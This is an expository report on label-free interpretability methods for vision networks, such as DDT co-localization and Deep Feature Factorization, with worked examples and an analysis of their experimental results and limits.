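# Label-free methods for identifying concepts learned inside neural networks

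## Descriptors, concepts and what "label-free" means

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers that are adjusted during training on examples. A trained network turns each part of an image or text into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through a series of stages called layers, and computes its output from the result. No one decides what the intermediate numbers should stand for, but they show regularities. For example, photographs of two different dogs may produce similar lists at the position of the head, or certain numbers may rise together wherever there is fur. Label-free methods search for such regularities and interpret them as concepts the network has learned, without using examples in which a person has already marked the concept. They can therefore find things that nobody thought to look for, but also regularities that come from the choice of photographs,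 the design of the network or the assumptions of the method. Much of the research concerns how to tell these apart.

### From an image to a grid of descriptors

Convolutional networks were for years the standard design for images. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers it covers, which is high where a particular local pattern occurs. This output is called an activation, and the map of one filter's activations over the whole image is called a channel. The next layer's filters run over these maps, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complex patterns, usually on a coarser grid. A layer with d channels on a grid of h rows and w columns produces h × w × d numbers.

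Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*. The widely used network VGG-16 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a block of 7 × 7 × 512 numbers after its last convolutional stage. One can split this block into 512 maps, one for each channel, or into 49 vectors of 512 numbers, called descriptors, one for each grid cell. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its descriptor depends on a wider area of the image.

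Label-free methods mostly work with whole descriptors because single channels can be hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues found that in their bird photographs, channel 464 was active on the tail of a pine warbler and on the head of a black-capped vireo, and concluded that a single channel carries weak meaning at best. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), however, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many channels that matched a recognizable object, part or texture. They found far fewer after rotating the channels into random mixtures, which leaves the information intact. Individual channels are evidently not arbitrary, but a concept may still be spread over many of them.

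A vision transformer produces a similar grid in a different way. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divide an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. The network maps each patch to a vector, of 768 numbers in the base model, and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra "class token", which belongs to no patch, collects a summary of the whole image. The patches then exchange information through attention. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, describe how the network derives a query, a key and a value vector from each patch's current vector. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of the other patch's value the first patch takes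 in. Each layer runs several of these exchanges in parallel, in units called heads.

In a vision transformer, every patch keeps its own vectors from the first layer to the last, and any of them can serve as its descriptor. A layer's output vector for a patch is called a patch token. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) contrasts this constant resolution with convolutional networks, whose deepest grids can be 32 times coarser than the image in each direction. However, every patch can draw on every other, so a late descriptor may hold information from elsewhere in the image. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) warn that most concept-finding methods had relied on a direct link between a position in the network and a position in the input, and that vision transformers break this link.

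### Comparing descriptors

A descriptor of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. The usual measure of likeness between two descriptors x and y is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two descriptors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in one descriptor does not change their cosine similarity, so it depends on the pattern of activations but not on their overall strength.

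Covariance concerns channels across many descriptors. It is positive for two channels that tend to exceed their averages at the same positions, negative for two that tend to move in opposite directions, and near zero when neither tendency prevails. For K descriptors x₁ to x_K with mean x̄, a single table holds the covariance of every pair of channels:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar{x})(x_k-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

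From this table one can compute the principal components. The first is the direction ξ₁ along which the descriptors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. (In the language of linear algebra they are the eigenvectors of the table, ordered by eigenvalue.) The score of a descriptor on the first component is

$$p_k=\xi_1^{\top}(x_k-\bar{x})$$

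The scores form a small map when placed back on the image grid, positive in some regions and negative in others. *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses that map to find an object common to a set of images.

### Concepts with and without labels

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) defines it as any notion that natural language can describe, which for images includes scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Lee and colleagues adopt much the same definition but also cite a stricter one, under which a concept has to matter to the model's decisions. The first definition presupposes a name and the second a role in the model's output, and a label-free search cannot supply either by itself. This report uses a less demanding definition, in which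 a concept is a recurring property of inputs that a method ties to a direction or a cluster of descriptors. Finding such a property leaves open whether people have a word for it and whether the network relies on it.

Labeled methods start from a concept and look for it in the network. In network dissection, Zhou and colleagues use images annotated with 1,197 classes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel, and check whether the places where a channel is most active coincide with the outlines of any class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ask the user for example images of a concept such as stripes, add random images for contrast, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". A probe is a classifier trained to predict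 an annotated property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations (reviewed in Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). These methods can test only for concepts that someone has supplied. A channel that tracks something missing from the annotated classes scores badly in network dissection, however consistent its behavior. Supplying examples does not guarantee a meaningful answer either, because even a random set of images produces a vector, as Kim and colleagues point out. They therefore typically repeat the training 500 times with different contrast images and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. A label-free method finds regularities first and leaves them to be named later, at the risk, as Lee and colleagues note, of returning groupings that no one can interpret.

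### Where labels still enter

"Label-free" means that the search for concepts uses no labels, though the network itself may have been trained with them. Wei and colleagues applied their 2017 method to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories, so those categories had already shaped the descriptors. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* shows how much training labels can matter by comparing two vision transformers with the same architecture and training images, one trained with ImageNet's labels and one, called DINO, trained without them. On 50 pictures of five kinds of animal, DINO's descriptors grouped mainly by body part, across species, while the label-trained network's descriptors grouped mostly by species, regardless of body part. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a few images, but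 because the architecture and training images were the same, the training labels are the natural explanation for the difference.

People may also have sorted the input images by category. A co-localization method, which looks for the region of each image that contains an object common to the set, is often run on a folder of airplanes and then on a folder of horses. The method isn't given the label "airplane", but whoever filled the folder chose images that all contain airplanes. *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections* (2020) tests algorithms in two settings. In the co-localization setting, the algorithm runs on each class separately and the scores are averaged. In the "true discovery" setting, it runs on the whole mixed collection as if it were a single class, without any category information.

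Labels return once the search is over. Someone has to look at a cluster and call it "wheel", and someone has to draw the boxes against which a localization counts as right or wrong. The usual test for a box is intersection over union, the area that the predicted box B_p and the annotated box B_gt share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\mathrm{area}(B_p\cap B_{gt})}{\mathrm{area}(B_p\cup B_{gt})}$$

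CorLoc, short for correct localization, is the percentage of images in which this ratio exceeds 0.5. The threshold is strict enough that a predicted box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. But when an image contains several annotated objects, matching any one of them is enough, so a method that boxes one dog out of five gets full credit for the image. *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections* therefore also reports the share of all annotated boxes that a method recovers. Neither measure supplies labels to the search itself, but if researchers use these scores to choose a layer or a threshold, the annotations have influenced the method's design.

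### Presence, variation and use

Suppose a method returns a direction that lines up with dogs' ears. This might mean that the descriptors contain information about ears, that ears account for much of the variation among descriptors, or that the network uses information about ears to compute its output. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Presence is the easiest to establish. The information is present if a simple rule can recover from the descriptors whether an ear is there. Belinkov stresses that little follows from this. Probes can extract a good deal even from networks with randomized weights. The review also describes an experiment in which the training data held a linguistic property constant, so that it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

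A separate measure, variance explained, is the share of the total variation in the activations that one can predict from a concept's value alone. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two unrelated facts, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others is odd). The networks learned to report both without error on new strings. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in a network of this kind, the easy fact explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy fact and no clear trace of the hard one. Any method that ranks directions by variance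 can miss a concept in the same way.

To learn whether the network uses a concept, one has to remove or alter the corresponding part of the activations and see whether the output changes. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether they rest on association, intervention or counterfactual inputs. Correlating or clustering descriptors is association, as is training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Kim and colleagues go beyond association with their labeled vectors by calculating how the score for "zebra" would respond to a slight push of the activations toward "striped". Under the demanding standard of Lampinen and colleagues (2025), a pattern of activity counts as a representation of something if one can reliably decode that thing from it and if changing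 the pattern changes behavior in the expected way.

The word "attend" needs care for the same reason. Here, a network attends to the ears if it relies on them, so that its output would change if the ears did. A transformer's attention weights are the proportions in which one position takes in values from the others, which is a different thing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested how well such weights indicate reliance in recurrent text models, which read a passage word by word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the researchers could often construct very different weights that left the prediction practically unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the verdict depends on what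 one means by explanation, and reported that the constructed weights performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. Their objection is a reason not to dismiss attention altogether, but a large weight still does not prove reliance.

The inputs that receive the most attention can differ from those that most affect a prediction. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation studied in number theory, from a sequence of 128 numbers, and then swapped activations between curves of different classes to measure the effect of each position. The 31st number had the largest effect but received less than 1% of the attention in the head that Konda tabulated. The 11th received the most, about 10%, but was not among the ten most influential positions. Attention correctly singled out the prime-numbered positions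 as a group but did not show which of them mattered most. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that raw attention weights do not reliably show what a patch contributes to a vision transformer's prediction, because information mixes from layer to layer and also travels along connections that bypass attention. Attention maps are still a common practical tool for debugging, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) observes, and they can suggest which patches are worth altering in a proper test.

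## Finding a common object by correlating descriptors

When a convolutional network processes a photograph of an airplane, some of the descriptors come from the airplane and the rest from the sky, the runway or people standing nearby. A co-localization method has to separate the airplane's descriptors from the others without outlines or boxes to learn from. Deep Descriptor Transforming (DDT) does this using little more than the covariance matrix of the descriptors from a whole set of images. It was developed from a simpler method that treats each image separately.

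### Adding up the channels of one image

The simpler method is Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation (SCDA), which Wei and colleagues designed in 2016 to retrieve pictures of the same bird species or car model. To do so, they first had to find the bird or car. They had concluded that no single channel could be trusted to mark it, but they reasoned that a place where many channels are active at once is more likely to be an object than background. SCDA therefore adds up all d channels at each grid cell (i, j):

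$$A_{i,j}=\sum_{n=1}^{d}S_n(i,j)$$

Here S_n is the map of channel n. SCDA then averages these sums over the image and keeps every cell whose sum exceeds the average. The kept cells usually form one large region and a few small ones, for instance on a plant or a cloud. SCDA keeps only the largest connected region and predicts the smallest upright rectangle around it as the box.

Wei and colleagues used VGG-16, trained on ImageNet's labels, without adjusting it to the new pictures. The predicted box overlapped the annotated one by more than half in 76.8% of the pictures of birds, 78.9% of dogs, 94.9% of aircraft and 91.0% of cars. Much of this accuracy came from keeping only the largest region. Without that step, the figures fell to 45.2% for birds and 59.8% for aircraft.

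These photographs suit SCDA because each shows one main object. In a busier scene, several objects activate many channels, and a sum over channels cannot show which object matters. *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a picture from a set of bicycles, SCDA marks a person and a signboard as well as the bicycle. In a picture from a set of dining tables, it marks a person and misses the table.

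### Using the whole set of images

DDT addresses this problem by comparing images. If every picture in a folder contains a bicycle, while people and signs appear in only some, then the activations of the channels that respond to bicycles should rise and fall together across the folder.

DDT runs all N images through the network and pools the descriptors from its last convolutional layer. If each image has h × w cells, the pool holds h × w × N descriptors, but images of different sizes can contribute different numbers. DDT then computes the pool's mean descriptor x̄ and covariance matrix, and takes the matrix's first principal component ξ₁, whose eigenvalue λ₁ is the variance along it. It scores each descriptor x on this component as ξ₁ᵀ(x − x̄).

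DDT enlarges each image's score map to the size of the image by copying the nearest value, which leaves every sign unchanged. It treats positive scores as the object and negative scores as everything else, keeps the largest connected positive region, as SCDA does, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains it.

The calculation is fast. Wei and colleagues pooled 120,941 descriptors of 512 numbers each from 171 airplane pictures, about 700 per picture, and all the steps after running the network took 5.7 seconds in total.

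They describe a positive score as a positive correlation that indicates the common object. Strictly speaking, the score is a coordinate, not a correlation coefficient. The correlations in the covariance matrix determine the direction along which the method measures it.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are two images with four cells each, and that the network has only two channels. In each image, one cell lies on the object and has the descriptor (3, 1), while three cells lie on the background and have the descriptor (1, 3). The pool of eight descriptors has the mean

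$$\bar{x}=\frac{2\,(3,1)+6\,(1,3)}{8}=(1.5,\;2.5)$$

Subtracting the mean leaves (1.5, −1.5) for an object cell and (−0.5, 0.5) for a background cell. The covariance table is

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.75\\-0.75&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries reflect that one channel is high where the other is low. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0, so all the variation lies along a single direction, ξ₁ = (1, −1)/√2. The scores follow from it:

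| Cell | Descriptor | After subtracting the mean | Sum of channels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | (3, 1) | (1.5, −1.5) | 4 | +2.12 |
| Background | (1, 3) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4 | −0.71 |

Thresholding at zero selects only the correct cell in each image. SCDA would find nothing here, because the channels add up to 4 in every cell and no cell exceeds the average. Only a method that uses the pattern of activations can distinguish the object from the background.

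The same result holds for any two kinds of cell. Let a be the object's descriptor, b the background's, and f the fraction of all pooled cells that lie on the object. Then

$$\lambda_1=f(1-f)\,\|a-b\|^2,\qquad p_{\text{object}}=(1-f)\,\|a-b\|,\qquad p_{\text{background}}=-f\,\|a-b\|$$

With f = 1/4 and a distance of 2.83 between the descriptors, these formulas give the numbers in the table. Zero is a sensible threshold because the object's score and the background's have opposite signs whatever the object's size. But real images contain many kinds of cell, and the first component follows the object only if nothing else in the set varies more. A small object is less likely to meet this condition, because an object covering 2% of the cells contributes about a tenth as much variance as one covering 25%.

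Adding a third image with four background cells and no object changes the scores to +2.36 for object cells and −0.47 for background cells, so the new image has no positive cells. This is how DDT recognizes an image that lacks the common object. However, it can't detect that a whole set of images lacks one, because the scores of the pooled cells always average zero. Some scores must therefore be positive whenever the descriptors vary, so DDT will draw boxes around something even if the images have nothing in common.

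### Which side is the object?

The covariance table doesn't determine the sign of ξ₁. If ξ₁ is an eigenvector of the table, then −ξ₁ is one too, with the same length and eigenvalue. If the example used (−1, 1)/√2 instead, the object would score −2.12 and the background +0.71, so DDT would draw its box around the background, and an image without the object would appear to be full of it.

Looking for what the images have in common is not enough to identify the object, because they can share a background too. Both images in the example contain more background cells than object cells. In a folder of airplane images, the sky may be almost as common as the airplanes.

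Wei and colleagues take the positive side to be the object but give no rule for fixing the sign, so anyone reproducing the method from their description has to choose one. The same problem arises in other fields. For electrical recordings of brain activity, *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) suggests flipping an eigenvector if the electrode with the largest absolute value in its map is negative. When a study computes a separate eigenvector for each person, another option is to flip those that disagree with the group average. This makes the signs consistent but doesn't show which sign is the object, and DDT computes only one eigenvector per set, so there is no group to average.

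If channels take the place of electrodes, the largest-value rule gives a tie in the worked example, since both channels have weights of the same size. One could instead apply the rule to cells and make the largest absolute score positive. This selects the object in the example, but by the formulas above it does so only when the object covers less than half of the pooled cells. If the object filled three of four cells, the rule would select the background. One could also follow SCDA's reasoning and choose the side with the higher total activation, but this again gives a tie in the example. Any such rule adds an assumption about what objects are like, and identifying the object depends on that assumption as much as on the covariance.

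### What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested DDT with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16 that was also trained on ImageNet's labels. PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012 are collections of everyday scenes with twenty kinds of annotated object, often several to a picture. Object Discovery has 100 pictures each of airplanes, cars and horses. The last test used six ImageNet categories that were not among the network's thousand training labels. The researchers ran the method on one category at a time and averaged the CorLoc scores, given here in percent:

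| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | Object Discovery | Six untrained categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 83.2 | 37.8 |
| DDT | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.1 | 69.1 |
| DDT with two layers | 48.5 | 51.1 | 87.4 | 70.4 |

DDT's advantage over SCDA is small on Object Discovery, where each picture shows a single object, and large on the crowded VOC scenes. This is expected if the gain comes from comparing images. On VOC 2007, DDT also came within a point of the 47.7 scored by the best competing method that used extra pictures known not to contain the object. These results are from 2017. Later work turned to descriptors from networks trained without labels, especially vision transformers, as *Image Segmentation-based Unsupervised Multiple Objects Discovery* (2022) describes.

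In the longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues add a two-layer variant, DDT+. It repeats the procedure on the convolutional layer just before the last one and keeps only the area that is positive in both results. The earlier layer also marks objects of other kinds, but it follows outlines more closely, so the last layer determines which object to keep and the earlier one trims its edges. DDT+ raised the score by about 1.5 points on most of the collections. The score fell slightly on Object Discovery because DDT+ missed one more car and one more horse.

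Wei and colleagues also used Object Discovery to test whether the method could spot irrelevant pictures, since 18% of its airplane pictures, 11% of its car pictures and 7% of its horse pictures do not contain the object. They ranked the pictures by the number of positive cells, taking a low count as a sign that the object is missing. The ranking separated the irrelevant pictures better than the one earlier method that could handle them.

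In the longer version, Wei and colleagues used DDT to filter 213,072 web pictures of 431 car models, removing those in which at most a tenth of the cells were positive. A standard network trained on the remaining pictures classified the models with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 66.9% without the filter. They also used DDT to draw boxes on about 10,000 web pictures and added these to the training data of an object detector, whose score on VOC 2007 rose from 73.2 to 76.0. This improvement is better evidence of the boxes' quality than a few well-chosen illustrations would be.

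The second component can also be informative. In the few pictures that Wei and colleagues show, it divides the object into parts, separating the heads of dogs from their bodies, and the wheels and engines of airplanes from the fuselage. They do not measure how often this happens.

### From "located" to "learned"

A correct box shows that the descriptors on the object differ consistently from those around it, but it does not by itself show that the network has learned a concept of that object. The best evidence on this question comes from the six categories that the network was never trained to name. DDT located 93.2% of the rhinoceroses, 80.8% of the stoats, 71.8% of the raccoons, 70.3% of the chipmunks and 68.2% of the wheelchairs, but only 30.3% of the rakes. The regions that DDT finds therefore need not match a class on which the network was trained.

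However, the network may have trained on images that resemble an "untrained" category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organizers drew the thousand training categories from ImageNet's much larger hierarchy, initially by choosing at random and then removing obscure ones. A category can therefore be missing from the list while close relatives are on it. For example, the list has no "stoat" but does have "weasel", a label with a very broad definition. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked an expert to check the pictures used to evaluate networks on the weasel class. Only 44% were labeled correctly, and many of the others showed polecats, ferrets, minks and other members of the weasel family. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the class consists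 mainly of least weasels and very similar species. Stoats are one such species, so the network had almost certainly trained on animals that look like stoats, and possibly on stoats themselves.

Training pictures can also contain objects without a label of their own. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the evaluation pictures show objects from more than one of the thousand classes. The pictures can also include objects that belong to none of these classes.

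The results for the six categories show that the descriptors carry information beyond the names used in training, but not that the network has a separate concept for each category. In a folder that contains only stoats, a direction that stands for "small furry animal", or just for "object and not background", would produce the same boxes as one that stands for "stoat". A correct box also does not prove that training produced the relevant pattern, since SCDA can locate objects even in networks with random weights.

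### Why people, bottles and chairs are hard to find

DDT's average of 46.9% on VOC 2007 covers wide variation between categories. It located 80.5% of the cats and 75.0% of the trains, but only 7.2% of the people, 8.5% of the bottles and 9.4% of the chairs. The low rate for people doesn't show that the network has learned almost nothing about them. Wei and colleagues do not test why DDT does poorly on these categories, so the explanations that follow are conjectures, some better supported than others.

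The training labels may explain some of these results. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that only three of the thousand categories are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), while 118 are breeds of dog. A network trained on these categories needs distinctive descriptors for dogs much more than for people, and DDT did locate 72.6% of the dogs. But this explanation does not fit bottles and chairs, because the list includes several kinds of each, such as "wine bottle" and "rocking chair".

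Even for people, the labels cannot fully explain DDT's results. SCDA's mistakes on the bicycle and dining-table pictures show that people can activate many channels strongly. Wei and colleagues also report that an earlier method by Li and colleagues, which used a network trained on the same labels, scored 24.3 on people. That method could choose among candidate boxes from a separate algorithm, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the network contained more information about people than DDT extracted. A direct test of the labels' role would require training the same network on labels that cover more kinds of people and running DDT again.

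Size is a better candidate explanation for the bottle score. An object that covers few grid cells contributes little variance, as the formula for λ₁ shows, and other things in the scene easily outweigh it. An error of one grid cell on each side of the box also matters more for a narrow bottle than for a train. The two-layer variant was meant to sharpen outlines, which should reduce such errors. Wei and colleagues single out the bottle pictures as ones where it visibly helps, but the score for bottles on VOC 2007 stayed at 8.5. Rough outlines alone are therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

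Keeping only one connected region can cause failures in cluttered images. If two identical chairs stand side by side, their positive cells merge and the method draws one box around both. That box has twice the area of either chair, so its overlap with each is exactly one half, and CorLoc requires more than one half. Both chairs count as missed even though every positive cell lies on a chair. The same can happen with people in a group. Wei and colleagues published an example of this merging in 2016, in which SCDA's box covers two dogs.

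A 2015 method that used hand-designed image features and no trained network offers some indirect evidence. On VOC 2007, it located only 4.0% of the bottles and 8.6% of the chairs. A network's training labels cannot explain these low scores, so the pictures themselves must be difficult, and size and clutter are the more likely causes for these two classes. The same method found 15.3% of the people, twice as many as DDT, so the training labels may well play a part in DDT's score for people. Separate scores for large and small bottles, or for pictures with one chair and with many, would help show whether size and clutter are responsible.

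### The image set as hidden supervision

Wei and colleagues call DDT unsupervised and use "co-localization" and "unsupervised object discovery" as two names for the same problem. But *Image Segmentation-based Unsupervised Multiple Objects Discovery* describes co-localization as a weakly supervised version of object discovery. There is a good case for this view, because sorting pictures into folders by category amounts to labeling each one "contains an airplane" or "contains a horse". Methods that everyone calls weakly supervised use the same kind of label. The main difference, as Wei and colleagues explain, is that those methods also need pictures without the object. Even the web pictures collected for the detector had labels of a sort, because the researchers found them by searching for category names.

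One can estimate how much the sorting contributes by undoing it. *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections* reports scores for the method of Wei and colleagues, apparently in its two-layer form, on sorted and on mixed pictures. For comparison, it gives scores for a method called rOSD, which matches candidate regions between pairs of similar images and so does not need one object common to the whole set:

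| Collection | DDT+, sorted | DDT+, mixed | rOSD, sorted | rOSD, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Discovery | 87.9 | 75.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| Six untrained categories | 74.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 59.4 |
| VOC 2007 | 48.7 | 43.4 | 46.7 | 49.3 |

(The scores for sorted pictures differ a little from those that Wei and colleagues published, and for the six untrained categories the researchers had to download a new selection of pictures.)

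The VOC figures are hard to compare because the score for sorted pictures is an average over categories, while the score for mixed pictures gives more weight to common objects. This may partly explain why rOSD scores higher on the mixed pictures. The categories in Object Discovery are of similar size, so the change in averaging should matter less there, but DDT+ still lost 13 points, and it lost nearly 12 on the six untrained categories. Its results evidently depended partly on the pictures being sorted. rOSD lost only one point on Object Discovery, so this dependence comes largely from DDT's use of a single direction for the whole set, not from a limit on what the descriptors contain.

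DDT+ still drew a correct box in 63.2% of the mixed pictures, even though rakes, rhinoceroses and wheelchairs have no object in common. The direction it used therefore cannot be specific to any of the six categories. It probably separates objects in general from backgrounds, which agrees with the view in *Toward unsupervised, multi-object discovery in large-scale image collections* that such descriptors carry a strong signal independent of category. DDT may find much the same direction when it runs on a folder of stoats, in which case the name "stoat" would come from whoever chose the pictures. One could test this by applying the direction found on stoats to pictures of rhinoceroses. If it marks the rhinoceroses equally well, "stoat" is too narrow a name for it.

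## Splitting descriptors into several concepts

DDT uses a single direction, which can only divide a picture into the object and everything else. But a picture of a motorbike contains wheels, a frame and perhaps a rider, and their descriptors also differ from one another. Further principal components may separate these parts, but each component won't necessarily match a single recognizable thing. Clustering and matrix factorization instead return several concepts at once, each with its own map.

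### One approximation, three constraints

Put the descriptors of all the images in a table A, with a row for each of the n grid cells and a column for each of the p channels. The common methods all approximate this table by a product of two smaller ones:

$$A\approx UV^{\top}$$

The table V, of size p × k, is the dictionary. Each of its k columns is a vector of channel activations that stands for one concept. The table U, of size n × k, holds the coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in each cell. The analyst chooses the number of concepts k, called the rank, and the method looks for the U and V that make the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² as small as possible. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the methods differ only in the constraints they place on the two tables:

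| Method | Constraint | What stands in for a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The center of one cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles | A sum of components with positive or negative weights |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | U and V contain no negative numbers | A sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |

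A sparse autoencoder fits the same formula. It computes U with a small network and limits how many coefficients can be nonzero.

A small example shows what the constraints do. Suppose that one channel responds to wheels and another to windows, and that there are three cells. PCA here subtracts the mean first, as DDT does, and keeps one component, while the other two methods look for two concepts:

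| Cell contains | Descriptor | k-means cluster | PCA score | NMF coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (4, 0) | 1 | +2.83 | 4 and 0 |
| Window | (0, 4) | 2 | −2.83 | 0 and 4 |
| Both | (2, 2) | 1 or 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 |

k-means has to put the mixed cell in one of the clusters, and either choice gives the same error. PCA is the most economical, since one component and the mean reproduce all three descriptors exactly. But its component means "wheel rather than window", and the mixed cell scores 0 because the two cancel. An empty cell with the descriptor (0, 0) would score 0 as well, so this map cannot distinguish a cell with both things from a cell with neither. NMF gives the mixed cell some of each.

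NMF's concepts are easier to interpret because they can only add. If a cell has a large coefficient for a concept, no other concept can cancel its contribution. A principal component has two ends that may both need a name, and its contribution may mainly correct for another component. NMF also avoids DDT's problem of choosing a sign, although someone still has to decide which factor is the object. For the same k, NMF has a somewhat larger error than PCA, and it works only if the activations contain no negative numbers. Many convolutional networks meet this condition because they replace every negative activation with zero.

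### Heat maps from Deep Feature Factorization

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applies NMF to the same kind of pooled descriptors that DDT uses. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) stacks the descriptors of N images, each with h × w cells, into a table of N·h·w rows and factorizes it at rank k. It then cuts each column of U back into N grids of h × w cells. Each grid is a heat map that shows where one concept appears in one image, and DFF enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image. All the images share one dictionary, so the concept that marks a head in one picture should mark heads in the others. The order of the rows has no effect on the factorization, so the factorization does not use the positions of the cells, including which cells are neighbors.

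Collins and colleagues factorized descriptors from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 with increasing values of k, using small sets of pictures, each set taken on a single occasion. In pictures of a gymnast, the single factor at k = 1 covered most of her body. At k = 2 her midsection separated from her limbs, at k = 3 her arms separated from her legs, and at k = 4 a new factor marked the beam. In pictures of elephants, the factors separated the legs, torso, back and head. Each value of k requires a separate factorization, so the factors at k = 3 need not subdivide those at k = 2. The nesting therefore reflects structure in the descriptors, and Collins and colleagues take it as evidence that the network groups parts hierarchically.

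The factors matched hand-drawn parts less closely than these descriptions suggest. For the elphants at k = 4, the overlap (intersection over union) was 58% for a factor covering torso, back and head together, 36% for the head, 20% for the torso and 16% for the legs. The scoring rule partly explains this, because it turns each factor's heat maps into a yes-or-no mask by keeping the strongest quarter of all values in the image set. A part that fills 5% of the pixels therefore cannot score above about 20%, even if the factor marks it perfectly. The coarse grid of the last layer also blurs the outlines.

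At k = 1, DFF becomes a co-localization method like DDT. Its CorLoc on VOC 2007 was 42.9%, or 43.5% after a refinement step that adjusts the heat maps to edges in the image. The best of the methods that Collins and colleagues compared it with scored 42.0%. They did not include DDT, which scored higher than DFF on average. However, DFF found 19% of the people, far more than DDT did. This is further evidence that DDT misses information about people that the descriptors contain, although the two studies may have selected their pictures differently.

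Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the single factor at k = 1 may highlight the background. This would happen in the worked example for DDT, which has two object cells (3, 1) and six background cells (1, 3). NMF does not subtract the mean, so its one factor has to fit the raw activations, most of which come from the background. The best factor, scaled to length 1, is about (0.47, 0.88). Its coefficient is 2.3 on the object and 3.1 on the background, so the heat map is brighter on the background. At k = 2, NMF can reproduce both kinds of cell exactly.

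A higher rank can also reveal things that only some of the pictures contain. In pictures of motorbikes, one factor at k = 4 marked people, who appear in about 60% of the images. Such factors still need names. For pictures of cows and horses, Collins and colleagues named three factors after looking at only five of about 140 images. The refined factor for cows' heads overlapped the annotated heads by 45.2%, compared with 41.6% for a method trained on outlined parts. For horses' heads, the overlap was only 31.1%, compared with 47.2% for the trained method.

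### Finding the concepts of a class

DFF finds what recurs in a set of pictures. Three later methods use similar mathematics to explain how a classifier recognizes a particular class, such as "police van". They change what goes into the table A and add ways to check or refine the result.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which clusters pieces of images instead of grid cells. ACE takes 50 pictures of a class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar pixels, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with gray, and records the activations at a late layer. k-means then sorts the 7,250 segments into 25 clusters by their activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each center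 and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures. It ranks the remaining concepts with the importance score that Kim and colleagues designed for labeled concepts.

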